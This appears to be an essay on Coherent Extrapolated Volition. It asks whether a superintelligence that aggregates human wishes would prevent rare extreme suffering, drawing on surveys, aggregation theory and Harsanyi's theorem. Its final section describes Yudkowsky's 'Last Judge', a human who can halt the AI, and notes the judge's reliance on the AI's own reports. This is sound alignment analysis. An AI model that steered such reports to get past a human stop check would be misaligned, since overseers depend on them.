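| Extreme happiness | Extreme suffering | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness | Extreme suffering | 82% | 4.5 |
| Extreme happiness | Mild suffering | 62% | 1.6 |
| Mild happiness | Mild suffering | 65% | 1.8 |
| Mild happiness, equally intense | Mild suffering, equally intense | 62% | 1.6 |

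The study in the bottom row is the best evidence that people give suffering some extra moral weight, because it removes most of the doubt about intensity. The extra weight is modest, and many people give none. In that study, 37 per cent of participants said it would be enough if 50 or 51 per cent were happy, and 51 was the most common answer.

The middle rows are odd if we read them as exchange rates. If the scale is taken literally, one person at −100 is equal to a hundred people at −1. Someone who weighed happiness and suffering equally would therefore want 99 per cent of people to be happy when the happiness is mild and the suffering extreme, but participants asked for only 82 per cent. When the happiness is extreme and the suffering mild, 1 per cent would be enough, but participants asked for 62 per cent. Many of them may just have wanted a comfortable majority to be happy, without thinking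 much about the intensities.

People give much more suffering-focused answers when asked about bringing about suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a pilot study in which the same research group asked 172 people when they would press a button to create a new world. On average, they wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. In a small survey, Tomasik asked 99 people whether they would accept a minute of extreme suffering in return for extra years of happy life, and about 45 per cent said that no number of years would be enough. Caviola and colleagues describe an older pilot by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, in which pressing a button would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. All 14 participants refused,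 and all but one said that no number of beneficiaries would change their minds.

These refusals seem to reflect a belief that some suffering is too bad to outweigh, but they could also come from a rule against hurting people. For example, many people who would not push a man off a bridge to save five others still agree that one death is a better outcome than five. Even so, asking what an AI should create is more like deciding whether to press a button than judging a world that already exists, so these answers may be the more relevant ones for CEV.

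The team found no asymmetry on another question. They asked 157 people to imagine a world of a million people who were neither happy nor unhappy, and then to add one more person. Participants thought adding somebody at +100 improved the world about as much as adding somebody at −100 worsened it. The researchers had expected the unhappy person to count for more.

The largest survey, Tegmark's (2017) *Superintelligence survey*, is the least informative. Tegmark asked people what a future civilisation should strive for. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, about a third of the first 14,866 respondents put minimising suffering highest, making it the most popular aim. But the respondents chose to take a survey that accompanied Tegmark's book about AI, so they may not be typical despite their number. We also can't tell from this answer how much happiness a person would give up to prevent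 suffering.

### From survey answers to extrapolated wishes

In the vast future that Vinding describes, there are about 100 million happy people for each one in torment. That ratio is about a million times higher than the strictest average ratio above. By those averages, most people would approve of such a future.

Another study by the same team makes approval less certain. Participants compared civilisations that differed only in size. They preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but on average they slightly favoured 1 billion over 10 billion. The median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people. When the people were unhappy, participants preferred the smaller civilisation, and this preference grew stronger as the numbers rose.

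Suppose that happy people beyond the first 1.5 million add no value, and that each life in torment cancels the value of three happy ones. Then 500,000 lives in torment would cancel all the value that happy people could ever add. If one person in 100 million lived in torment, any population above 50 trillion would be worse than none, and the vast future would hold far more people than that.

The Center for Reducing Suffering infers that ordinary people already think it more important to prevent huge miserable populations than to create huge happy ones, and that the gap may widen at larger scales. The study stopped at 10 billion people, so the second claim is a guess. The first may depend on a worry about overcrowding or scarce resources. The researchers told participants to assume there would be neither, but some participants' comments suggest that they could not put the idea aside. If that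 is why they disliked large happy populations, the dislike would disappear under CEV, which asks what people would want if they knew more.

Some of a person's answers therefore imply that the vast future would be good, while others imply that it would be bad. Yudkowsky calls this kind of conflict "muddle". The extrapolation would have to settle which of these judgements the person would give up, and we can't tell which from today's answers.

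Two of the experiments provide slight evidence, since Caviola and colleagues told some participants to follow their first gut reaction and others to think long and hard. Those who thought harder paid more attention to the total amount of happiness or suffering and less to the average. One question compared 1,000 people at −100 with the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at −90. Participants tended to prefer the larger group, even though its average is less negative only because it includes more people close to the worst suffering imaginable. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant that neither was better and lower scores favored the larger group, the average was 3.3 among those who went with their gut and 3.65 among those who reflected. Reflection had a clearer effect on judgments about happy populations, where it made people more willing to see value in extra happy lives, although the difference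 between the two effects could have been due to chance.

If more thought does make people care about totals, it makes a huge happy population more attractive to them and a huge miserable one more alarming, without changing how they weigh one against the other. Asking people to think hard during a survey that pays 40 cents is also very different from giving them years of education and argument. The participants were all American, whereas CEV would extrapolate everyone. The surveys also covered only happiness and suffering. Van Gogh may have suffered more than he enjoyed, as the researchers note, but few people would wish for his sake that he had never been born. Extrapolated people might accept more suffering than these surveys suggest if they thought it came with enough art, knowledge or love.

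Some would argue that the extra weight on suffering is a bias that reflection should remove. An animal that overlooks a danger may die, while one that overlooks a pleasure usually gets another chance, so evolution may have made bad things affect us more than good ones. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* answers that suffering is urgent in a way that missing happiness is not. If nobody exists to want some happiness, failing to create it has no victim. This argument does not depend on how intense pain feels. Evolution can also explain why people want descendants and a large future for their kind, so suspicion of evolved attitudes does not clearly favour either side.

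Philosophers have reflected on the matter more than most people. Ord wrote that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering replied by naming several who have supported it or something close to it, including Clark Wolf, Thomas Metzinger and Ingemar Hedenius. It also said that academic philosophers more often accept some asymmetry between suffering and happiness than a strict symmetry, and that some may keep quiet about bleak views to protect their careers. Mogensen's argument for a threshold, which he does not endorse, shows that reflection can also lead towards suffering-focused views. It therefore seems likely that a mild priority for suffering would remain common after reflection and that strict negative utilitarianism would remain rare. It is harder to predict how common the view in between would be, that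 some suffering is too severe to outweigh, because how often people express it varies widely with the question they are asked.

### Whether more reflection would drive people apart

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that today's moral agreement is little evidence of what people would agree on later. Almost everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but these help with nearly any goal. Once technology has supplied them, people have to decide what to use them for. Someone who cares only about pleasure might want to become a mind in constant, undifferentiated bliss, while someone who cares about fulfilling people's wishes might see little point in a mind with hardly any wishes. Some agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when the United States government was pressing it to do so and the church's president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove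 of the practice.

Above all, people have reflected very little so far, and their values may move much further apart as they reflect more. The Forethought essay describes reflection as at least partly a random walk, in which two people who start at the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* had raised a similar worry years earlier. One commenter replied that people have cooperated more and more over history, and another answered that CEV is an algorithm and does not simply continue historical trends.

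The random walk leaves out any pull towards a common point. In a simple model, each person's view is a point on a line representing how heavily they weigh suffering, and each round of reflection moves it a random step with a typical size of 1. After t rounds, the view is typically √t from where it began, which is 100 after 10,000 rounds. If good arguments also move each view a tenth of the way towards one particular point in every round, its typical distance from that point settles at about 2.3, however long the process continues. Whether people drift apart therefore depends on whether anything pulls their views towards a common point, even weakly.

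CEV itself tends to draw people's values together, because it extrapolates people as if they had grown up together and influenced one another. Suppose that 95 people stand at 0 on the line and 5 stand at 100, and that everyone keeps moving towards the group's average. They will all end up at 5. The AI would find perfect agreement, but the concern of the five would almost have vanished. Real people also respond to arguments, so five people with a good argument might instead persuade the rest. But social influence alone tends to move a minority most of the way to the majority's view.

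Strongly suffering-focused views should become more common if reflection spreads people's views out, even if it doesn't shift the average. For example, if views form a bell curve and only those more than three standard deviations above the average count as strongly suffering-focused, about one person in 740 now holds such a view. If reflection tripled the spread without moving the average, about one person in six would pass the same mark. But an equal number would end up just as far from the average on the other side, and the two groups would have to find something to agree on.

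The argument for divergence is also about a more demanding kind of agreement than a ban on torture requires. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would converge on the exact view that leads to a nearly perfect future, which they regard as a narrow target. People who disagree about the best future, such as someone who lives for pleasure and someone who lives for wisdom, may still agree that nobody should be in agony. But where torment is a rare side effect of something that many people want, small differences in how much weight they give it could decide whether it happens.

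Many people might also refuse to follow their reflection wherever it led. They could choose AI advisers who already share their outlook, as politicians do with human advisers. Or they might act like someone who buys his partner a birthday present even though he suspects that endless ethical reflection would stop him favouring his partner over a stranger. This is less of a problem for CEV, because the AI predicts people's conclusions without waiting for anybody to accept them. But CEV also extrapolates people as they would wish to be extrapolated, so a person who sees her more reflective self as alien might ask for that self's conclusions to be left out. Some of the values on Tomasik's list could survive because the people who hold them would not want them open to question.

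### If there are moral truths, and if there are none

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. If moral realism is true and reflection tends to find moral truths, reflection could move people's values towards those truths, rather than in random directions as in the random walk. A suffering-focused person could then expect her view to spread if it were true, so she would have to take the result of extrapolation seriously as evidence. If nearly everyone who knew all the facts and had heard all the arguments rejected her view, it would probably be mistaken, and an AI that disregarded it would not be neglecting anything as important as she had thought.

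Even if everyone came to hold suffering-focused views, CEV might not act on them. The Forethought essay suggests that the moral truth could strike most people as weird, and that they might not want to act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does not, everyone could conclude that nothing makes up for a life in torment and still prefer a future that contains such lives. CEV would follow that preference, because it acts on what people wish. If moral belief does always motivate, people may prefer not to learn truths that would require them to give up something they love. Convergence could also come from a bias that all humans share, so a suffering-focused person might reasonably ask what caused it before changing her mind.

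If there are no moral truths of this kind, she has much less reason to change it. Two people might both feel that no amount of happiness could make up for torment, and both be troubled by the sudden jump in badness that, as Ord argued, this belief requires. One might accept the jump and the other give up the belief, without either making a mistake about the facts or logic. They differ in how much they trust a strong first reaction over a tidy theory, and no further fact settles how much they should.

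Moorhouse and MacAskill call such choices free parameters and think there are a great many. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are the happiest and so about what to fill the universe with. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think it less plausible than many people suppose that all humans would converge on the same values while aliens and AIs ended up with different ones. In their view, either something about the world would lead very different minds to the same values, or even humans would still disagree. They put more hope in trade between people with different values than in everyone coming to agree.

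If there are no moral truths, the number of people who end up with suffering-focused values depends on how many start out near them and on how the programmers define good reflection. This gives suffering-focused people a reason to spread their concern before anyone builds such an AI, as Tomasik recommended. To the objection that CEV would detect and undo this attempt to influence the result, he replied that it would then have a great deal to undo, since every population is shaped by influences that nobody chose for their fairness. For example, it might also have to correct for the number of Catholics, which is as high as it is partly because their church discouraged birth control.

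In an update from 2013–14, Tomasik wrote that he had become more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV and to compromise between value systems in general. He was still apprehensive about the conclusions CEV might reach, but he thought "the best should not be the enemy of the good". He described cooperation as giving up some of what you want to avoid getting nothing. This gives a suffering-focused person who expects to remain outnumbered a reason to support CEV only if its way of combining people's wishes gives her some of what she wants.

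## Whether adding up many people's wishes favours indifference

Suppose 100 people have settled wishes after extrapolation, and 5 of them are suffering-focused. The AI has to decide whether to allow a practice that hurts beings outside the group, such as a painful way of keeping animals. If the AI allows it, each of the other 95 people gains a benefit b, and each of the 5 bears a loss L, which represents how strongly she opposes the practice. The AI could read everyone's wishes correctly and still either permit or ban the practice, depending on how it adds those wishes up.

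### One practice under three rules

If the AI counts heads, it allows the practice by 95 to 5 whenever the majority gains anything from it, even if b is the pleasure of slightly tastier bacon and L is lifelong horror. If the 95 gained nothing, they would have no reason to vote, and the 5 would win. A head count is therefore hardest on the minority when the majority has a small stake in the practice.

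If the AI instead adds up the strengths of people's wishes, it compares a total benefit of 95b with a total loss of 5L. It forbids the practice when L is more than 19 times b, because 19 people benefit for each person who objects. CEV's coherence rule is closer to this sum than to a head count, since it can let a tenth of humanity with firm wishes block 60 per cent with muddled ones. The earlier scoring model counts opposition double, which lowers the threshold from 19 to 9.5.

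The AI could also cap each person's scale, so that 0 is the worst outcome in her own view and 1 is the best. No loss can then exceed 1, so the losses of the 5 add up to at most 5. The 5 win only if 95b is less than 5, so b must be below about 0.053.

In the table, an ordinary person's whole scale, from the worst outcome to the best, has a length of 1. An L of 10 means that a suffering-focused person cares ten times as much about this one practice as an ordinary person cares about the difference between the two ends of that scale.

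| b | L | Head count | Sum of strengths | Each scale capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | Allows | Forbids (0.095 against 5) | Forbids (0.095 against 5) |
| 0.1 | 1 | Allows | Allows (9.5 against 5) | Allows (9.5 against 5) |
| 0.1 | 10 | Allows | Forbids (9.5 against 50) | Allows (9.5 against 5) |
| 0.9 | 10 | Allows | Allows (85.5 against 50) | Allows (85.5 against 5) |

### Why Yudkowsky expects the minority to win

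The top row of the table matches Yudkowsky's example on Arbital, in which vegans "should be decisive" against cruelty to animals because few others would gain much from it. Both the sum and the capped scale support his conclusion there, provided b is small. He doesn't need an extreme assumption about how strongly vegans feel.

For many practices it probably would be. The benefit that counts is how much better the practice is than its best substitute, and a superintelligence could offer very good substitutes. If it can make a steak identical to one from a cow, b falls to the value a person places on the steak having come from a cow.

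Someone who wants the suffering itself would not accept a substitute. Arbital's would-be God-Emperors, who want to own and hurt artificial people, are the extreme case. A more ordinary case is someone who thinks the wicked deserve to suffer and would reject a painless imitation of punishment if he knew about it. Someone who values wild nature because it is untouched by humans has a similar reason to refuse a gentler version.

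The benefit can also be large when nobody wants any suffering but preventing it takes a lot of resources. Suppose that safeguards against torment in computer simulations use up part of everyone's computing power, and that the 95 value computing power in proportion to how much they have, from 0 for none to 1 for a full share. If the safeguards take 1 per cent, b is 0.01, and on a capped scale the 5 can still insist on them. If they take 6 per cent, b is 0.06 and the 95 win, however strongly the 5 feel. Yudkowsky's claim is much more likely to hold for hamburgers than for a civilisation that wants to run enormous numbers of simulations with as little computing power as possible.

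If the AI caps scales, a minority that objects to many things is at a further disadvantage. Ten equally bad practices must share one scale, so each can have an L of at most 0.1, and the 5 can stop a given practice only if b is below 0.0053. Yudkowsky accepts a disadvantage of this general kind. He thinks it fair that people who want animals protected should have to use some of their influence to protect them.

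### What Harsanyi's theorem settles

All of these sums assume that the AI can compare the strength of different people's wishes. Measuring strength within a single person is easier. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain the method with fruit in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Suppose someone likes bananas best, coconuts least and strawberries somewhere in between. If she is indifferent between a strawberry and an even chance of a banana or a coconut, the strawberry is halfway up her scale. If she is indifferent between a strawberry and a 10 per cent chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise, the strawberry is a tenth of the way up.

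Economists call the resulting numbers utilities. They show how far apart a person's own options are, but their scale is arbitrary, since multiplying all her utilities by a thousand would describe the same choices. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, gives the example of Alice, who prefers coffee to tea, and Bob, who prefers beer to vodka. Their utilities alone give no meaning to the claim that her preference is twice as strong as his. Similarly, "L is more than 19 times b" means nothing until we specify how to compare a suffering-focused person's unit with another person's.

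The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a group's ranking has to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The main conditions are these:

- Each person ranks gambles consistently, according to the axioms of expected utility theory, and so does whoever decides for the group.
- If everyone thinks one prospect at least as good as another, and someone thinks it better, the group's ranking puts it higher.

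Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, give the theorem in a form that amounts to:

V(p) = w₁v₁(p) + w₂v₂(p) + … + wₙvₙ(p) + c

Here p is a prospect, which may involve risk, v₁(p) is its utility for the first person, and w₁ is the positive weight on her utility. The constant c makes no difference to any choice. The weights are unique once the utility scales are fixed, provided that for each person there is some choice that matters to her alone.

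*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on LessWrong, applies this to an AI that combines everyone's preferences. It warns that any rule other than a weighted sum can lead the AI to choose something that everyone thinks is worse than an available alternative. A head count can lead to such a choice. Suppose there are 20 practices and a different group of 5 people objects to each, so that everyone is in the minority exactly once. A head count allows all 20. Each person gains b from 19 of them and loses L from the remaining one. If L is 30 times b, everyone ends up worse off by 11b than if the AI had banned them all. Allowing everything becomes bad for everyone once L exceeds 19b, which is also the point where the sum of strengths switches from favouring each practice to favouring a ban. Finding this point requires no comparison between people, because each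 person weighs her own gains against her own loss.

This argument works because different people are outnumbered on different practices. If the same 5 suffering-focused people object to all 20 practices, the other 95 gain 20b each and never lose. Those 95 have no reason to want a different rule, so the AI doesn't override a unanimous wish by siding with them.

A weighted sum would not necessarily help the 5 either. If each of them has weight u and each of the others has weight w, the sum forbids the practice when uL is more than 19wb. The theorem permits both a u large enough to produce a ban and a u small enough to produce indifference. Harsanyi thought that moral agents have to act as if they could compare different people's utilities, even if there is no fact about how they compare. Programmers who wanted CEV to add up wishes would have to do the same.

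Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about how much the theorem supports utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected that it only concerns how to represent preferences. Other sets of numbers represent the same preferences equally well, and the group's ranking need not be a sum of those numbers. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend the link to utilitarianism. They start from a utilitarian ranking of risk-free outcomes and show that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank social outcomes by a version of the utilitarian sum that still includes weights. The dispute matters less for CEV, which aims to serve people's wishes and does not define what is good for them.

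Some suffering-focused people don't satisfy the continuity axiom, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B. Suppose A is a galaxy full of bliss, B is an empty galaxy and C is a galaxy containing one life in torment. Someone who would choose the empty galaxy over any gamble with the slightest risk of torment violates continuity, and no finite L describes her wish. If the AI treats her L as infinite, she overrules everybody else, but if it substitutes a very large number, enough beneficiaries can outvote her.

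She could hold a similar view without violating the axiom. Suppose that each extra happy life adds less value than the last, so that their total value approaches a limit, and that one life in torment is bad enough to outweigh that limit. Then no number of happy lives makes up for the torment, but a one-in-a-billion risk of it might still be worth taking. An AI could give this wish a finite strength and add it to other people's wishes.

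Others deny that the AI should rank prospects in Harsanyi's way at all. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagined six people who want the same indivisible slice of pie. Rolling a die might be the fair way to decide who gets it. But a weighted sum never ranks the die roll above all six of its possible results, so an AI that followed one would have no reason to prefer rolling the die to picking a winner. If CEV is supposed to be fair between people with opposed values, its designers might reasonably give up Harsanyi's conditions and look for another kind of procedure, such as bargaining.

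### What a capped scale protects and what it mutes

For those who keep the sum, capping is a popular way to set the weights. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed that the only rule satisfying a weakened version of the economist Kenneth Arrow's axioms for collective choice is to scale each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and then add them. Karni and Weymark reach the same rule by adding an axiom of impartiality to Harsanyi's axioms. Under this axiom, if only two people care about a choice and they want opposite things equally strongly, the two options must count as equally good. Karni and Weymark measure strength on the 0 to 1 scale, which treats everyone as having the same capacity for wellbeing, whether or not they do. They acknowledge that this is a moral judgement.

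The strongest reason for a cap is that it limits the influence of fanatics. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. They mainly discuss how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is true, but adding up different people's uncapped strengths has the same weakness. A single person with this view would outvote the rest of humanity on every lie. Someone who wished just as strongly for sinners to burn would outvote everyone else on that. Suffering-focused people who want L to count without limit would have to let his wish count without limit too.

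The cap also limits the influence of people who really do care more than others. In the third row of the table, each of the 5 cares a hundred times as much about the practice as each of the 95, yet the 5 lose. Without the cap, they would have won by 50 to 9.5.

How much it mutes them depends on which outcomes set the ends of the scale. If the AI rescales for each decision separately, and the only options are to allow the practice or ban it, then allowing it is worth 1 to each of the 95, however little they care, and banning it is worth 1 to each of the 5. The capped sum becomes a head count again. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject this kind of scaling, partly because it ignores that a decision can matter more on some views than on others. It can also recommend A over B, B over C and C over A.

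They would set the scale across all the decisions that might come up, which makes b much smaller. On Karni and Weymark's measure of strength, a benefit of 0.05 is worth as much to someone as a 5-percentage-point rise in his chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst. If the worst outcome is his own endless torture, hardly any practice is worth that much to him.

But L shrinks too. In Vinding's vast future, 10^24 of 10^32 people live in torment. For a strict negative utilitarian who counts victims, the worst outcome might be a future in which all 10^32 do. On her scale, the torment in Vinding's future would then give an L of only 10^-8. Five people like her could prevent it only if the benefit to each of the others was below about 5 × 10^-10. An absolutist who thinks any torment makes a future as bad as it can be would have an L of 1, as would someone who had never considered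 how much worse things could get. The cap therefore gives less influence to someone who cares how many victims there are than to someone who treats any torment as the worst outcome.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord make the same complaint using the example of a woman who is 99 per cent sure of a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the remaining 1 per cent to an absolute ban on lying. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying. If the two views' scales are given equal ranges, the lie is as bad on the absolutist view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she has to tell the truth. They find this incredible and propose equalising the scales' variance instead, which measures how widely each scale's values are spread around their average.

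Suppose that half of all possible futures contain the practice and half do not, and that in one future in a trillion, something a million times worse happens. Someone who counts victims gives −1 to futures with the practice, −1,000,000 to the far worse ones and 0 to the rest. The absolutist gives −1 to every future with any torment in it and 0 to the rest.

| How the AI scales each person | L for someone who counts victims | L for an absolutist |
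|---|---|---|
| Equal range from worst to best | 0.000001 | 1 |
| Equal variance, measured in standard deviations | 0.89 | 2 |

Equal variance reduces the absolutist's advantage from a factor of a million to a little over two. But the result now depends on the probability the AI assigns to the terrible future. If that probability is one in a thousand instead of one in a trillion, the victim-counter's L falls to about 0.00003.

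People could also change their values to gain influence. Demski points out in *Comparing Utilities* that giving everyone's utilities an equal range rewards people who push all their preferences to the extremes. If they can't misreport their preferences, they have an incentive to change themselves until they really hold the extreme ones. An AI that read people's minds would detect lies, but it would presumably count convictions that people had sincerely cultivated. A movement that expected a capped CEV would therefore gain more by teaching that any torment is intolerable than by teaching that less torment is better. Giving everyone's utilities equal variance removes the incentive if everyone agrees on how probable the outcomes are. Demski notes that people generally don't agree, and reports a voting theorist's warning that the method may work badly for that reason.

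There may be no neutral way to choose a scale. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about an earlier stage of the search for a good one, reports no clear winner. It also reports that any scaling method that respects unanimous preferences can be manipulated by lying, unless it makes one person a dictator. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively favour variance. This is awkward for CEV because Yudkowsky wanted the programmers to keep their moral opinions out of the AI, and by choosing a scale they would be deciding how much the concern of the 5 is worth.

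### Weak concern shared by many

So far the 95 have not cared about the suffering. Suppose instead that nearly everyone minds it a little. Each of the 95 keeps animals on her own farm and gains 1 unit of benefit, but she also loses 0.02 units for every such farm that exists, including her own. If she closed only her own farm, she would lose 1 and be spared 0.02, so she keeps it open. If all 95 farms closed, she would lose 1 and be spared 1.9. An AI that asked each of the 95 about her own farm would find them all in favour of keeping it, but if it asked whether any such farms should exist, it would find nobody in favour, and even a head count would support a ban.

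Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, applies this reasoning to the far future. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it, such as an end to factory farming. As with street lighting, everyone would like others to pay. In the essay's main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy and can fill it either with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of her own simulations a thousand times more than a galaxy of the shared good, so if they act separately, they all choose simulations. If they all agree to choose the shared good instead, each gets a million galaxies of it rather than one galaxy of simulations, and is a thousand times better off.

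The same arithmetic applies to preventing suffering. Suppose each of a million people values one unit of resources spent on prevention at 1/10,000 of a unit of her own consumption. Nobody will fund prevention alone, because she would give up one unit for something worth 0.0001 units to her. But if everyone gives up one unit, each gets prevention worth 100 units to her. People deciding separately would therefore leave in place suffering that they would all agree to end together.

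That result depends on how many people care and on what the others want.

| What the million people want | Combined value of one unit of prevention, which costs 1 |
|---|---|
| All of them value it at 1/10,000 | 100 |
| 10 per cent do, and the rest do not care | 10 |
| 1 per cent do, and the rest do not care | 1 |
| 1 per cent do, and half a per cent value the opposite equally | 0.5 |
| 60 per cent do, and 40 per cent value the opposite equally | 20 |
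| 40 per cent do, and 60 per cent value the opposite equally | −20 |

If only 1 per cent of people value prevention, it barely covers its cost, and the slightest opposition makes it not worth funding. The 1 per cent could make up for their small numbers by caring more. If each valued a unit of prevention at 1/100, the total would again be 100. Each would still be unwilling to pay for it alone, so even quite committed people can end up doing nothing. They could pool their own resources, but a general levy would lose a majority vote, because 99 people in 100 would be paying for something they did not value.

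In the last row, the majority gains from funding suffering rather than preventing it. For instance, 60 per cent of people might have a faint wish for wrongdoers to suffer, too faint for any of them to spend anything on it alone, but strong enough to act on when their wishes are added together. A joint decision strengthens weak wishes whatever they are for, and here the victims would have been better off if everyone had kept spending their resources on themselves. Forethought recognises this danger and gives two examples, excessive punishment and turning large parts of space into nature reserves. It considers the reserves merely worthless, but someone who worries about wild animals would consider reserves full of them much worse than that. Forethought does not expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values are not directly opposed.

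It also warns that coordination could make a group easier to threaten with something all its members dislike. The members might still benefit overall, judged by their own values. People who care mainly about preventing bad outcomes might not, since they would bear the risk of the threats but share little of the gain.

A more common problem may be that people agree on something else. Forethought mostly assumes that value is linear in resources, so that the billionth unit is worth as much as the first. A group with linear values puts everything into whichever shared good has the highest combined value. If each of the million people valued a unit of happy civilisation at 1/5,000, its combined value would be 200, against 100 for prevention. All their resources would then go to happy civilisations, even though every one of them cared about suffering. Prevention would do better if its first units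 took especially few resources, as they might if people can design the worst suffering out of a civilisation before building it.

People may also prefer to cooperate with those who are most like them. In one of Forethought's examples, nationalists value a benefit to their own country a hundred times as much as one to the world, so they gain more from a pact among a billion compatriots than from one among ten billion people. Concern about suffering could narrow in the same way if humans agreed to abolish the agony of minds like their own but left out insects or unfamiliar kinds of digital mind.

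If people's preferences are not linear, acting together may change little. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, whatever it buys. Someone who gives 2 per cent would not raise that to 50 per cent on learning that a joint scheme had made each unit a million times more effective. People with such preferences put the same amount into prevention whether they decide separately or jointly.

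Where a joint decision would help, somebody has to organise it. Forethought examined contracts that take effect only if 90 per cent of people sign. Each person has a reason not to sign, hoping that enough others will. In Forethought's model, 100 million people who value the shared good at a thousandth of their own consumption succeed 99 per cent of the time. If they value it at a hundred-thousandth, they almost never succeed, although each would gain $900 for a contribution of $1. People might also alter themselves to stop caring, to avoid being asked to pay. Forethought concludes that a government with the power to tax is the best solution known, though taxes also take money from minorities for projects they do not want.

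CEV could do without contracts, because the AI would work out everyone's wishes and act on the total. Nobody could avoid sharing the burden by pretending not to mind the suffering, and anyone who asked the AI to leave that wish out of the count would only make prevention less likely. But this works only for questions the AI decides collectively. Yudkowsky hopes that CEV will set a few background rules and leave the rest to people's own choices. If it leaves painful farms or simulations to individual choice, 95 people who all wish there were none could each go on running their own.

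## Vetoes and checks

When an AI adds up people's wishes, a minority loses whenever enough other people gain. A veto lets its holder rule out an outcome without having to outweigh anyone, but it doesn't let them choose what happens instead. How much a veto helps a suffering-focused minority therefore depends on who holds it and what happens once they use it.

### Rights written in beforehand

If the programmers wrote a ban on torture into the AI, they would be using a veto before anyone else had a say, and the victims would not need to win a vote later. In 2004 Yudkowsky refused to write in any such right. He defended the refusal to Christian Rovner, a correspondent who worried that four-fifths of humanity might disenfranchise the rest. Yudkowsky answered that the AI can learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them, so if most extrapolated people do not believe in a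 certain right, the AI has no other source for it. He also asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of such a right to have power over him if he did not share it.

Rovner said he wanted the minority to have power only over themselves. Yudkowsky thought even this settled too much in advance, because the programmers would have to decide where one person's sphere ends and another's begins. Nobody could correct their mistakes afterward. A collective procedure can turn itself into a system of individual rights, but people who decide everything separately have no means of changing the rules between them. Yudkowsky had once been a libertarian who ruled out even the slightest touch without consent. He later became unsure, and if he had built an AI in the meantime, the rule would have been permanent. This makes it easier to believe his estimate that he would get at least three rights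 in ten wrong.

He does not object to rights as such. He expected people to adopt a bill of rights later, and it might bind every system after that, even if people changed their minds. He also expected the majority to complain afterwards that the programmers should never have left these rights open to a vote.

His caution does little harm if he is right about that, but if he is wrong, the victims suffer for a decision they had no part in. Arbital acknowledges the problem when it asks what fairness to the majority would mean for the artificial people whom the majority wants to hurt. It would also be much worse for the programmers to wrongly leave out a ban on torture than to wrongly include one, because someone would be tortured, whereas a mistaken ban would only deprive some people of a use of their computers that they valued.

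Yudkowsky's best defence is to ask what he would advise al-Qaeda's programmers if they were about to build a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake, and then to follow the same advice himself. They too could point to victims, such as the children whom unbelievers lead into hell, and insist on writing in a ban on unbelief. He would want them to leave it out. Someone who wants to write in a ban on torture can reply that hers does not depend on disputed religious claims, but she is still asking for an exception that she would deny to others.

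A ban that people could repeal might reduce the risk on both sides. If the programmers wrote in a ban on torture but let 85 per cent of extrapolated people repeal it, the ban would survive in Yudkowsky's case, where 80 per cent of people are selfish, but not in Arbital's, where 90 per cent are. The 85 per cent threshold would also make an honest mistake harder to correct, which is why Yudkowsky did not want the initial dynamic to require near-unanimity for changes to itself.

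### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky was more willing to let someone stop the AI than to let anyone steer it. In one version of his plan, a person called the Last Judge reviews the extrapolated outcome before the AI acts on it, then answers 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. The judge cannot ask for changes, because a person who could edit the outcome would in effect rule the world. Arbital adds that the programmers should learn nothing beyond the 0 itself, and suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the judge answers 0.

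After a refusal, Yudkowsky would let the programmers try another way of extrapolating, but only about three times in all. Choosing among three results gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3). Choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits, which he would regard as a sign of incompetence. One alternative method he suggests starts from an idealised human with an initial push towards altruism. Suffering-focused people might prefer that to the original.

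The judge would mainly struggle to tell a terrible future from one that is only strange. Yudkowsky points out that Americans in 1800 would have found much of the year 2000 horrifying, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He is certain that something about a good future would horrify people today. He would therefore want a tolerant, broad-minded judge, but such a person might decide that rare torment, too, only looks wrong to someone from the past.

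The judge also has to notice the torment. In Vinding's vast future, about one person in 100 million lives in agony. A judge who looked at lives chosen at random would need to see about 300 million to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of these people. At one life per second, without sleep, that would take nine and a half years. The AI could report the number, but the judge would then have to trust the AI to pick out the facts that matter. A judge who knew the number and shared the average view in the surveys, that three happy people make up for one in torment, would let the future go ahead.

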